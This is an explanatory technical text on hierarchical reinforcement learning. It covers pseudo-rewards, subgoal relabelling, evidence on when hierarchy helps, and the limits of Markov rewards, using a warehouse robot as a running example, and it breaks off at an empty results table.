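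The designer could also set the pseudo-rewards to the true values of the exit states, which here are −10 and −2. The recursively optimal policy is then hierarchically optimal too, provided the worker has every action available. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 how to find these values automatically, by guessing them, solving the whole hierarchy, correcting the guesses and repeating. Dietterich reported that their procedure provably reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but that it may take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy. In practice, he relied on the designer to choose the pseudo-rewards.

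Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it allows a worker to be reused across jobs. A worker that leaves the room the same way regardless of what comes next can serve in any job, although the best door depends on the job. He proved that MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy with probability 1 under standard conditions, including enough exploration.

However, a recursively optimal policy can still fail if a subtask's ending is badly chosen. In a similar maze, Dietterich considered a subtask for the second room that ended when the robot reached the goal or left the room. From most places, the nearest way to end the subtask was through a door back into the first room. The manager would then send the robot back to the second room, and the cycle would repeat forever. Counting only the goal as success fixes this case, but Dietterich found such mistakes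 easy to make and expected them to be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

### Reward-respecting subtasks

Sutton returned to the problem with other colleagues in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a reward-respecting subtask, the worker receives exactly the task reward while it runs. When it stops, it also receives a stopping value $z$, which draws on the agent's own estimate of how much reward it can still earn from there. Again leaving out discounting, the worker maximises

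$$R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_K + z(S_K),$$

where $S_K$ is the exit state.

In the two-door room, with stopping values equal to the agent's estimates, the near door is worth $-3 - 10 = -13$ and the far door $-5 - 2 = -7$, so the worker takes the far door. After the goal moves and the agent corrects its estimates, the near door is worth $-4$ and the far door $-14$, so the worker switches to the near door without any help from the designer. MAXQ's workers also collect the task reward on the way, but their exit values are constants that someone has to set and update.

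The contrast with HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic is greater, since their workers receive no task reward. Suppose the warehouse robot's task reward subtracts 1 for each step and 3 more for each wet cell it crosses with a parcel, and the direct route crosses ten such cells. The total reward for a delivery is -280 by the direct route and -270 by the way round. A reward-respecting worker therefore takes the way round, while a worker rewarded only for reaching the bay quickly takes the direct route through the water. Respecting the task reward doesn't help if the designer forgot to include the wet floor in it.

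If the stopping value equalled the estimated value of the exit state, every subtask would call for the same behaviour as the main task, and there would be no point in having several. The 2022 paper therefore concentrates on subtasks whose stopping values favour states in which a chosen feature is high. One subtask might favour standing in a doorway, and another holding a parcel. Unlike potential-based shaping, which adds reward without changing the best policy, a bonus for a feature is meant to change what the worker does, so its size matters. In the original two-door room, a bonus of more than 6 for the near door would bring back the 13-step journey.

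The method also needs good estimates of the exit states' values. The agent has to learn these from the task reward, and it has little information about them before its first success. If both doors start with an estimate of 0, the worker takes the near one, as it would without a stopping value. When the goal moves, the worker keeps using the wrong door until the agent corrects its estimates. The value of an exit state also depends on what the manager will do next, so the worker's objective changes as the manager learns. A worker tuned to one job is less useful in another, and Dietterich accepted recursive optimality to avoid this loss.

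### Why a changing worker misleads the manager

The conflicts described so far come from the levels' rewards. Levels that learn at the same time can also interfere with each other's learning, even when their rewards agree.

Many agents store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, because collecting more is slow. A manager's record contains the state, the subgoal it chose, the reward that followed and the state the worker reached. Suppose that early in training the manager sets the subgoal "ten cells east", but the poorly trained worker ends up four cells east and three north, and no reward follows. Later, the worker can reliably go ten cells east. The old record still pairs that subgoal with the wrong place and no reward, so a manager that learns from it will undervalue a good subgoal. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because the effects of the manager's choices change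 while it is learning them. *S3* (2026) points out that the worker has a similar problem, since the subgoals it receives change as the manager learns.

The manager could learn from fresh experience only, as earlier goal-setting methods generally did, but this wastes data. Nachum and colleagues instead rewrote the old records. HIRO replaces the recorded subgoal with one that would make today's worker likely to take the recorded actions. It considers ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. For each candidate $\tilde g$, it compares the recorded actions $a_i$ with those the current worker $\mu$ would choose:

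$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)\rVert^2.$$

The candidate with the highest score becomes the new label. In the example, this is probably "four cells east and three north" or something close to it, so the record describes fairly accurately what the current worker does.

Hierarchical Actor-Critic replaces, in hindsight, the subgoal the manager requested with the state the worker actually reached. Liu and Jing describe this as pretending that the lower level is already optimal. The method also copies the worker's experience with different goals attached, so a failed attempt to reach one state counts as a successful attempt to reach another.

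Levy and colleagues illustrated the effect in a corridor of five squares, with the agent in square 1, the goal in square 5 and a worker that gets two steps per subgoal. For simplicity, they assumed that the worker always happened to move right. The manager first sets square 5 as the subgoal, and the worker reaches square 3. The manager sets square 5 again, and the worker reaches it. After this run, the manager has learned to set square 5 as the subgoal when the agent is in square 3. Early in the second run, it learns to set square 3 when the agent is in square 1, which completes the plan. A flat agent learns one more square per run, so it needs four runs.

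*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* sets out the limits of both replies. Hindsight relabelling is correct only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the worker's path. The wet floor breaks this condition if the manager loses reward whenever the robot carries a parcel through water. Suppose an early worker happened to go round the water on its way to the bay. The relabelled record shows no penalty for "go to the bay". But the trained worker, rewarded only for arriving, takes the quickest route and goes through the water on every trip. The manager therefore overrates the subgoal, because the record omits the water penalty the designer added.

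HIRO's relabelling can handle path-dependent rewards because it matches the worker's actions. However, it changes which subgoal the manager learns about. Once "ten cells east" is relabelled as "four cells east and three north", the record provides no direct evidence about the value of giving the current worker the original subgoal. The manager still needs that value because it has to compare subgoals the worker has never carried out.

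### Subgoals the worker cannot reach

Hindsight creates a further difficulty because it trains the manager as if its worker were perfect. The manager will then choose the shortest series of subgoals it has found, whether or not the real worker can follow it. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017), which presents a fuller version of Hierarchical Actor-Critic, adds subgoal testing to counter this. Occasionally, the worker tries to reach the subgoal using its current policy without its usual exploration noise. If it fails within its allotted attempts, the manager stores the original subgoal with a penalty, and so learns what the present worker can do. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) adopted both hindsight techniques and subgoal testing, and reported that all three were effective.

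A manager can also adapt too much to a weak worker. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes managers that accommodate the worker's limited exploration, so the agent stays near its starting point. In the opposite case, the manager keeps setting distant subgoals, and the worker fails so often that it has little to learn from.

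Luo and colleagues measure reachability as the worker's distance from the subgoal at the end of a subtask, divided by its distance at the start. A worker that moves from a distance of 10 to 3 scores 0.3, and one that moves from 5 to 2 scores 0.4, so the first attempt counts as better even though it ends farther from the subgoal. When the ratio is high, their method reduces the worker's reward and also penalises the manager, which learns to avoid such subgoals but still estimates their value from the task reward alone. The method outperformed HIRO and several other algorithms on simulated maze and robot-arm tasks.

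They also proved an upper limit on how far the learned policies can fall short of the best ones, and it rises with the worst ratio. The limit is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and subtasks of ten steps, it exceeds 70,000 times the largest reward for a single step, while no two policies can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The proof is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

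*S3* argues that hindsight methods treat only the symptoms of non-stationarity. It gives the manager an extra reward for subgoals with predictable outcomes, on the grounds that a subgoal is useful only if the worker can carry it out reliably. Predictability alone doesn't make a subgoal useful, since "stay where you are" has the most predictable outcome. The task reward therefore has to outweigh the extra reward.

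Any such addition can also interfere with what the designer asked for. If the blue parcels sit on a shelf that the robot often misses, penalising the manager for unreachable subgoals favours fetching both red parcels first. The penalty was added to make learning easier, but here it works against the designer's rule about alternating colours.

### When the levels learn separately

Many robot systems train the two levels separately. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a planner takes an instruction and generates a series of images showing how the scene should look at successive moments. A controller then moves the robot arm to match each image. Both levels learn from recordings of people operating the robot, so neither is trained on the other's behaviour. The planner may therefore generate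 scenes that a human operator could produce but the controller can't.

The proposed remedy, ORCHID, runs the two levels together, keeps only the attempts that complete the task, and retrains both levels on them. Neither level has a reward of its own, so an attempt that matches every image but fails the task is discarded. On CALVIN, a benchmark that gives a robot up to five instructions in a row, the average number completed rose from 2.69 to 4.28 after three rounds.

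To find out which level had adapted, Grislain and colleagues retrained each one on the first round's successful runs, using the same amount of data as before, and tested all four pairings of the old and new versions.

| Planner | Controller | Instructions completed in a row | Runs that completed all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2.69 | 29.0% |
| New | Old | 2.45 | 24.4% |
| Old | New | 2.86 | 33.4% |
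| New | New | 2.89 | 34.7% |

The new planner generated subgoal images that the old controller could match more closely, yet together they completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues explain that an image leaves out many important details, such as how to approach or grip an object. The old controller had learned to fill in these details for subgoals in the style of a human operator, but the new planner's subgoals had a different style.

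The new controller had become better at working with the planners' subgoals but worse with subgoals taken from human demonstrations. With the human subgoals, the old controller succeeded on 90.0% of tasks and the new one on 87.6%.

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the controller, since retraining the planner as well adds only 0.03 instructions. The total gain of 0.20 is also much smaller than the gain of 1.59 over three rounds. The training data grew during those rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the larger gain came from better matching. ORCHID also needs some initial successes. If the original planner and controller almost never complete a task together, they have few good runs to learn from.

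## Does hierarchy help an agent learn long tasks?

Hierarchy creates problems that a flat agent doesn't have, such as unreachable subgoals and levels that disrupt each other's learning. A flat policy can always represent the best behaviour, so hierarchy is worth these problems only if it makes learning more efficient.

*Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) notes that the best policy a hierarchy permits usually differs in value from the optimal flat policy. A hierarchical agent can therefore learn its best policy quickly and still get less reward than a flat agent would after enough training.

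The claimed benefits of hierarchy for exploration, credit assignment, transfer and planning need separate tests, because a hierarchical agent may learn faster than a flat one thanks to only one of them.

### How much of the benefit is exploration?

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to separate these benefits. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on four tasks: walking to the end of a U-shaped corridor, pushing a block out of its way, and two tasks that involved pushing a small block to a target. Over ten million training steps, HIRO and two other hierarchical methods performed well, while ordinary flat agents made hardly any progress.

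HIRO's manager normally sets a new subgoal every ten steps. This interval determines both how long the robot pursues each subgoal while gathering experience and how many steps each of the manager's training records covers. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. Records longer than one step were crucial on two of the tasks, but lengthening them further brought no consistent gain. Pursuing each subgoal for longer tended to help on three tasks. However, agents that picked a new subgoal at every step often made some progress too, so the length of the manager's decisions could not explain the whole advantage of hierarchy.

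They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It took 30% of its training examples from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. If a choice such as "go three metres east" were easier to learn about than a set of forces at the joints, HIRO would have kept its lead even when the flat agent could learn from the same experience.

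The shadow agent needed multi-step returns to do so. An ordinary flat agent updates its estimate for a state using one reward and its estimate for the next state. With a three-step return, it adds up the rewards from three steps before relying on an estimate, so credit moves back three steps at a time. Longer returns would move credit further, but three steps worked best. Flat agents that used multi-step returns without HIRO's experience still made almost no progress.

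This left the experience itself as the likely source of HIRO's advantage, so Nachum and colleagues built two flat methods that explore in a similar way. Explore & Exploit trains one agent to earn the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen places. At regular intervals it picks which agent acts next, choosing the task agent 80% of the time, and both agents learn from all the experience collected. Switching Ensemble trains five agents on the task reward and picks one at random to act during each interval. Neither method has a manager that learns which subgoals suit the task.

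Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the robot had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when a block stood in the robot's way. Both methods nearly always did better when an agent stayed in control for several steps.

These results are strong evidence that the robot didn't need a manager, but the two methods still use ideas from hierarchy. Explore & Exploit has a goal-reaching policy much like HIRO's worker, and a person still has to choose floor positions as the goals. Merging the separate neural networks into one made HIRO and both flat methods worse, so dividing the learning between networks helped even when no network set goals for another. Nachum and colleagues also caution that they studied a small set of tasks and hierarchies with fixed-length decisions, and didn't test transfer.

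They recount a similar finding by Jong, Hester and Stone from 2008, in gridworlds, which are much simpler. Exploration was again a key benefit of options, but only when the researchers designed them specially and built in a great deal of task knowledge. Most of the remaining benefit came from storing experience and learning from it repeatedly, which helped flat agents just as much.

### What remains when exploration is out of the picture?

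Offline reinforcement learning removes the exploration problem because the agent learns only from a fixed record of behaviour. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used this setting to compare flat and hierarchical agents on records of up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual size.

Their four simulated tasks were harder than the four-legged robot's. In one, a robot arm moved eight cubes into a given arrangement. In two others, it pressed buttons to solve a smaller and a larger version of the puzzle Lights Out, and in the last, a humanoid crossed a giant maze. Scripted controllers had produced the records by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons and walking to random places, with no information about the goals the agents would later face.

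The comparison separates two ways of shortening a task. Multi-step returns reduce the number of estimates that credit must pass through. A two-level policy gives each level less to learn, because the manager only picks a subgoal and the worker only has to reach something nearby. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues introduced for the study, does both. Its manager, trained to imitate the recorded data, proposes 32 states that the agent might reach 25 or 50 steps later and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The worker imitates the recorded actions that led to such states. The manager chooses again at every step, so SHARSA avoids the losses from committing to an option. In a variant called double SHARSA, the worker also proposes 32 actions and picks the best.

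The table gives average success rates (%) for agents trained on 100 million steps. SAC+BC is a flat method that trains an agent to maximise reward while staying close to the recorded behaviour.

| Agent | Levels | Eight cubes | Smaller puzzle | Larger puzzle | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Imitation only | Two | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| SAC+BC | One | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
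| SAC+BC with multi-step returns | One | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| SHARSA | Two | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | Two | 22 | 94 | 72 | 68 |

In the maze, the flat agent with multi-step returns beat every hierarchical agent. It also closed most of the gap on the smaller puzzle. These results fit those of Nachum and colleagues, who found that a flat agent could get nearly all the benefit of hierarchical training from multi-step returns.

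The eight-cube task gives the clearest evidence that a second level helps. All five flat methods that Park and colleagues tried scored zero at every dataset size, while a two-level method that only imitated the data reached a 26% success rate. Park and colleagues explain that the right action depends on a distant goal in a complicated way, and that a manager and worker each have something simpler to learn. But SHARSA was still far from mastering the task. It succeeded 97% of the time on one of the five test arrangements, 58% and 24% on two others, and almost never on the remaining two. Its average success rate fell from 36% to 21% when the dataset grew to a billion steps.

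The flat and hierarchical agents learned from the same records, and each made five million training updates. For each task, the researchers tuned how closely each flat method stayed to the recorded behaviour. Computation was less equal, because SHARSA trains a policy for each level and compares 32 subgoals each time it acts. To see whether a flat agent would succeed with more computation, Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC on a billion steps with networks up to 35 times larger. The largest took eight days to train and still didn't solve the eight-cube task. This check used one-step returns, so it doesn't show how well a very large flat agent with multi-step returns would do.

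### Why errors grow with the horizon

Park and colleagues attribute much of the flat agents' trouble to how they learn values. A one-step agent corrects its estimate for each state using its estimate for the next, so an error near the goal can spread back to the start, with further errors added along the way.

Park and colleagues tested this explanation on an artificial task called combination-lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each state along a line of up to 4,096 states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. They compared DQN, the flat baseline for option-critic on Atari games, with a version of it that used 64-step returns.

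With one-step returns, the value of the starting state depends on a chain of about 4,096 estimates, compared with 64 for 64-step returns. If each estimate in the chain added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the one-step agent's value for the starting state would be wrong by about 410 and the 64-step agent's by 6.4. In the experiment, both agents matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the goal, and its success rate fell faster as the line got longer. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

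The 64-step agent did have very helpful data. Half of its training segments consisted of 64 correct actions in a row, which an agent acting at random would produce about once in $2^{64}$ attempts. Park and colleagues gave the one-step agent the same segments, and it did worse with them than with its own data, so the segments don't explain the difference by themselves. But the experiment shows little about how an agent would obtain such segments. Park and colleagues acknowledge that multi-step returns assume the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over short stretches. If the warehouse robot had wandered for 50 steps in every record, a 50-step return would measure how much reward wandering earns.

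A second level shortens the chain of estimates, but a 4,000-step task with subgoals 50 steps apart still needs 80 in a row. Park and colleagues leave open how to add more levels simply and in a way that still works with more data.

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares flat and hierarchical ways of passing reward back through a sequence of decisions. It reports an advantage for hierarchy across a range of tasks, even after removing its benefits for exploration, generalisation and transfer. This conflicts with the shadow agent's results. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, since a flat agent with multi-step returns kept up with the hierarchical agent in mazes but failed completely with eight cubes. The result may also depend on the choice of flat method.

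### What kind of task makes hierarchy pay?

Experiments on a handful of tasks can't show when to expect a saving in general, so theory is more helpful here. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the saving to repeated subproblems. In their definitions, as restated in *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the designer divides the states into separate regions, and each region forms a smaller decision problem with its own exit states. Two regions are equivalent if their states can be paired up so that every action has the same effects and the same rewards in both.

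Suppose the warehouse has 20 identical aisles of 50 cells, each with a single doorway. A flat agent has to learn what to do in 1,000 cells. A hierarchical agent that knows the aisles are equivalent can learn what to do in the 50 cells of one aisle, and then only has to learn how the 20 doorways connect. This reduction depends on the aisles being identical and on each having a single doorway. If the robot could leave an aisle from any cell, the manager would have to consider about 1,000 exit states, and its problem would be as large as the original one.

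Equivalence also depends on the rewards. If the designer adds a penalty for carrying parcels across a wet patch in one aisle, that aisle is no longer equivalent to the other 19, and the robot has to learn about it separately. Specifying behaviour more precisely can therefore remove some of the repetition that made hierarchy efficient.

Wen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret of an algorithm that exploits this structure. Regret is how much less total reward an agent earns while learning than it would have earned by following the best policy from the start. The algorithm learns a model of the environment and explores by Thompson sampling. It draws a model at random from those that fit its experience so far, then acts as if that model were true. Wen and colleagues also give conditions under which planning with options built from the repeated regions takes little computation and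 produces a nearly optimal policy. This is direct theoretical support for the claim that hierarchy helps with planning, but it applies only to environments that have this structure.

Having the right hierarchy can make an enormous difference. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which a learner without the hierarchy must suffer an average regret of at least the order of

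$$2^{W/2}\sqrt{H^2N},$$

where $H$ is the length of an attempt and $N$ is the number of attempts. A learner with the hierarchy has to plan only at step 0 and step $W+1$, and can achieve a much lower regret. The factor $2^{W/2}$ is 1,024 for $W=20$ and about a million for $W=40$. These are tasks built to make the point, however, and the learner gets its hierarchy for free. The same paper describes tasks that look compatible with a hierarchy but still force a learner that relies on it to lose reward in proportion to $H$.

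Older results have a similar limitation. Nachum and colleagues point out that guarantees for options generally assume the agent already has nearly optimal options, which is rare in practice.

Unsuitable options can make exploration worse than it would be without options. Klissarov and colleagues cite Jong, Hester and Stone for this too. Suppose a parcel lies five cells from a robot, which can choose among four single moves and three options that each take it to a far corner of the warehouse. If it chooses at random, the probability that its first five choices are all single moves is $(4/7)^5$, or about 6%, and most of those sequences won't lead to the parcel. Without the options, all five choices would be single moves.

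### Does the agent save anything on later tasks?

An agent that discovers its own options has to make up for the training steps this takes by learning later tasks faster. If finding a set of options takes five million steps and each new task then needs 400,000 fewer, the agent makes up the difference on its thirteenth task. A comparison on a single task would include all the discovery steps and almost none of the steps saved, while a comparison that starts with ready-made options would include only the steps saved.

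In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that many agents learn options they can hardly ever reuse. Such an agent treats a whole state as its subgoal, including details that don't matter. If the warehouse robot once found it useful to be holding a certain red parcel, its subgoal may also require the other three parcels to be where they were at the time. If each of those three can be in the store or at the bay, the robot needs eight options for holding the red parcel instead of one.

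Their agent tries to keep only the details that matter. While exploring, it estimates how novel each state is. When novelty jumps, it compares the new state with less novel ones from around the same time to find which parts of the image are responsible. It can do this by replacing each part in turn with the matching part of a less novel state and checking whether the novelty drops. The agent then creates an option whose subgoal checks only the relevant parts, and uses that subgoal as the worker's pseudo-reward.

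Bagaria and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with rare rewards, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. They report that it outperformed both flat agents and a hierarchical agent that found subgoals in the same way but required the whole image to match. The comparison with the hierarchical agent is more informative about transfer, because the two agents differ in what their subgoals include. The advantage over flat agents could again come from better exploration, since rewards were rare.

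Bagaria and colleagues accept that flat agents driven by novelty can also perform impressively. They argue for options because such agents explore without acquiring skills they can reuse or plan with. In support, they report that their own agent's subgoals depend on only a few features and that it achieves them in states that otherwise look quite different.

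## What can rewards at two levels express that a flat reward cannot?

The experiments on learning do not show whether a hierarchy makes a requirement easier to put into a reward. Part of the answer is mathematical, because no flat reward can express certain requirements, such as alternating the parcels.

### A proof with four parcels

Suppose that when the warehouse robot is at the loading bay, the state records only how many parcels of each colour are still in the store, and that every delivery takes the same time. If R stands for delivering a red parcel and B for delivering a blue one, the orders RBRB and BRBR alternate colours, while RBBR and BRRB don't. After two deliveries, the robot has delivered one parcel of each colour in all four orders, so it is in the same state.

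A flat reward doesn't depend on history, so what the robot earns in the second half can't depend on the order of the colours in the first. Suppose the robot earns $a$ for red then blue and $b$ for blue then red in the first half, and $c$ and $d$ for the same two orders in the second, with any discounting already included.

| Order | Alternates? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| RBRB | Yes | $a + c$ |
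| BRBR | Yes | $b + d$ |
| RBBR | No | $a + d$ |
| BRRB | No | $b + c$ |

The two alternating orders together earn $a+b+c+d$, and so do the other two, so the alternating orders cannot both earn more than both of the others. For example, a reward of 1 for fetching red in the middle state raises the total for RBRB, but it also raises the total for BRRB and leaves the total for BRBR unchanged.

The result holds even if deliveries take different times. RBRB and RBBR share their first half, so RBRB can earn more only if red then blue is the better second half. By the same reasoning, BRBR can earn more than BRRB only if blue then red is better.

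A flat reward can produce a robot that alternates if the designer picks one of the two alternating orders. A reward of 1 for fetching red at the start and again in the middle state gives RBRB a total of 2, more than any other order. This is enough if the robot always chooses its own first parcel and the designer doesn't mind which colour it is. But suppose the red shelf is blocked at first and the robot has to start with blue. After it has delivered one parcel of each colour, fetching red is still rewarded, so it delivers BRRB instead of alternating.

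### Remembering the last delivery

The problem disappears if the manager's reward depends on the previous option as well as the state. The robot's three options from earlier aren't enough, because every trip back ends with the same option, "deliver", whatever the robot was carrying. The designer has to split "deliver" into "deliver red" and "deliver blue". The manager can then earn 1 for choosing "fetch blue" after "deliver red", or "fetch red" after "deliver blue". RBRB and BRBR each earn 3, RBBR and BRRB each earn 2, and the orders that finish one colour before starting the other each earn 1.

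A flat reward works equally well if the designer adds the colour of the last delivery to the state. The middle state becomes two states, one for each colour, and the reward can favour red in one and blue in the other. The agent needs access to a record of the last delivery when it chooses, but it doesn't need a hierarchy here. A manager that observes only the parcel counts could not distinguish the two cases, whatever its reward.

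Whether a reward is flat depends on what the state includes. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, this reward depends on the past. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that converts a decision process with such rewards into an equivalent one whose rewards depend only on an enlarged state. A reward machine, an automaton that tracks past events, is another form of memory.

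A manager's reward that depends only on the state and the previous option still cannot express some tasks. Suppose the store holds two red, two blue and two green parcels, and the robot should deliver the last three in the same order as the first three. The fourth parcel should be red if the first three were red, blue, green, but blue if they were blue, red, green. In both cases one parcel of each colour remains and the previous option was "deliver green", so this reward, like the flat reward, cannot distinguish them.

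### How general is the limit?

The four-parcel argument is an instance of a result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. The paper considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It proves that, for each of the three, some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward.

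Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. The right action in one state therefore depends on the choice in the other, just as the robot's choice in the middle state depends on its first. A flat reward can't express this task even if the discount factor or the effects of the actions change. In another example, an agent on a grid should pick any direction and keep to it, but its state includes only its position, not the direction it has been going.

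Abel and colleagues distinguish two standards for capturing a set of acceptable policies. The stricter one requires all acceptable policies to earn the same amount, and more than every other policy. The looser one requires only that each acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one. Suppose the designer would accept any of the four orders in the table except BRBR. A reward of 1 for red first in each half gives the acceptable orders totals of 2, 1 and 1 and gives BRBR 0, which meets the looser standard. The stricter standard cannot be met, because giving the three acceptable orders equal totals also gives BRBR that total. Alternation fails both standards.

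A designer can check whether a suitable reward exists before training anything. The return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of the rewards for its states and actions, so each preference for one trajectory over another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming either finds a reward that satisfies all the inequalities or shows that none exists. For the parcels, it would find that $c > d$ and $d > c$ contradict each other. Abel and colleagues proved that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but that size includes the designer's list of acceptable policies or comparisons, which can be enormous for a long task.

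They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples, although a random set of policies may not resemble anything a designer would ask for.

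*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these proofs rest on counterexamples and don't give the exact conditions under which a task is expressible. It derives such conditions for three other ways of ranking policies. The limits apply only while the state stays fixed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolved one of the counterexamples by constructing a larger state.

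### Designing a reward for each level

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) defines the designer's problem for a two-level agent. Given an environment and a set of options, the designer looks for a pair of rewards that will train the agent to behave as wanted. The low-level reward $r_L(s,o,a)$ depends on the state $s$, the option $o$ that the worker is carrying out and the worker's action $a$. The high-level reward $r_H(o^-,s,o)$ depends on the previous option $o^-$, the state $s$ and the option $o$ that the manager now chooses.

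In practice, the designer adds terms to rewards that already exist. Writing $\tilde r_H$ and $\tilde r_L$ for these additions, the two levels receive

$$r_H = r_{\text{task}} + \tilde r_H \quad\text{and}\quad r_L = r_p + \tilde r_L,$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the task reward the agent expects while the option runs and $r_p$ is the worker's pseudo-reward. Each addition can depend on the same things as the reward it is part of. The designer can write the task reward and pseudo-reward once, and change only the additions when the requirements change.

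Qian and colleagues prove two properties. The first is that $\tilde r_H$ can express some requirements on the choice of subtasks that a flat reward can't. The proof uses two subtasks that lead to the same state but should be followed by different subtasks, like "deliver red" and "deliver blue" in the middle state.

The low-level reward $\tilde r_L$ can also express some requirements on how a worker carries out its subtask that a flat reward can't. Suppose the robot had to keep off the wet floor on its way to fetch a blue parcel but could cross it on its way to fetch a red one. In both cases it would be in the same cell with empty hands, so a flat reward would have to penalise both or neither. A low-level reward can apply the penalty only during "fetch blue". The earlier wet-floor rule doesn't require this, because the state records whether the robot is holding a parcel.

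A rule of this kind refers to what the robot is trying to do, which an observer can't always see. The rule also works only if the manager commits to its options. If the manager can reconsider at every step, it can choose "fetch red" while the robot crosses the water and switch to "fetch blue" on the other side without penalty.

Qian and colleagues call hierarchical rewards strictly more expressive than flat ones, which is true when both use the same environment state $s$. But they define the manager's decision problem on pairs of previous option and state, so $r_H$ is a Markov reward on a larger state. A flat agent whose state also contained the previous and current subtask could receive the same rewards.

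A designer who can express a requirement still has to decide how much weight to give it. A penalty of 3 for each of the ten wet cells was enough to make the reward-respecting worker take the dry route. A penalty of 1 would express the same rule, but the worker would drive through the water, losing 10 to save 20 steps. The penalty has to be more than 2 per cell to outweigh the steps saved. In one of Qian and colleagues' experiments, getting an agent to alternate objects was also highly sensitive to the size of the reward.

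*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hierarchical reward design" differently, for a hierarchy of the feedback signals that make up a reward rather than of the levels of an agent.

### From a written instruction to two rewards

Few people who want a robot to alternate parcels can write reward functions. Qian and colleagues therefore built L2HR (Language to Hierarchical Rewards), which uses a language model to turn written instructions into reward code. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024.

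The language model receives a description of the task, parts of the environment's code, a list of the options and actions, and the instruction. It also receives the approximate size of the task reward, so that it can scale its own reward to match. It first writes eight candidate low-level rewards. L2HR discards code that contains errors or refers to variables that don't exist, trains a worker with each remaining candidate, and keeps the workers that complete their subtasks. The language model then writes eight high-level rewards. For each valid one, L2HR trains a manager paired with one of the remaining workers. It returns the agents that complete the whole task. Three repetitions gave 24 candidates for each configuration.

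L2HR never checks during training whether an agent follows the instruction. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that other methods for generating rewards with language models typically rely on coarse signals such as success rates. A task success rate would be little help for requirements like alternation, because a robot that delivers every parcel but in the wrong order still succeeds.

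Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, also have a language model write rewards that depend on the agent's current subgoal. They aim to speed up learning by assigning credit for progress towards each subgoal, whereas Qian and colleagues want to control how the agent does the task.

### What happened in three simulated domains

Qian and colleagues tested L2HR in three simulated environments. In Rescue World, a robot on a grid delivers food and medical supplies through eight subtasks of up to about ten steps each. It should avoid danger zones while carrying supplies and finish delivering one type before starting the other, which they call persistence.

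In iTHOR, a simulated household, the agent moves two apples and two eggs from a table to a sink. It should alternate between apples and eggs, as the warehouse robot should alternate colours, and stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool when going to pick up or put down an egg. This task also has eight subtasks, each taking up to about 30 steps. In Kitchen, based on the video game Overcooked, the agent makes a salad in five subtasks and should chop tomato, then onion, then lettuce. Fixed controllers carry out the Kitchen subtasks, so only the manager needs a new reward.

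For comparison, Qian and colleagues trained two-level agents on flat rewards written by the same language model. Another set of agents received only the task reward and pseudo-reward. Experts also wrote both kinds of reward by hand. The table shows the percentage of policies with the highest possible score on the high-level requirement. For rewards written by the language model, the percentages include only policies that completed the task.

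| Reward | Rescue World: one type at a time | iTHOR: alternate | Kitchen: chopping order |
|---|---|---|---|
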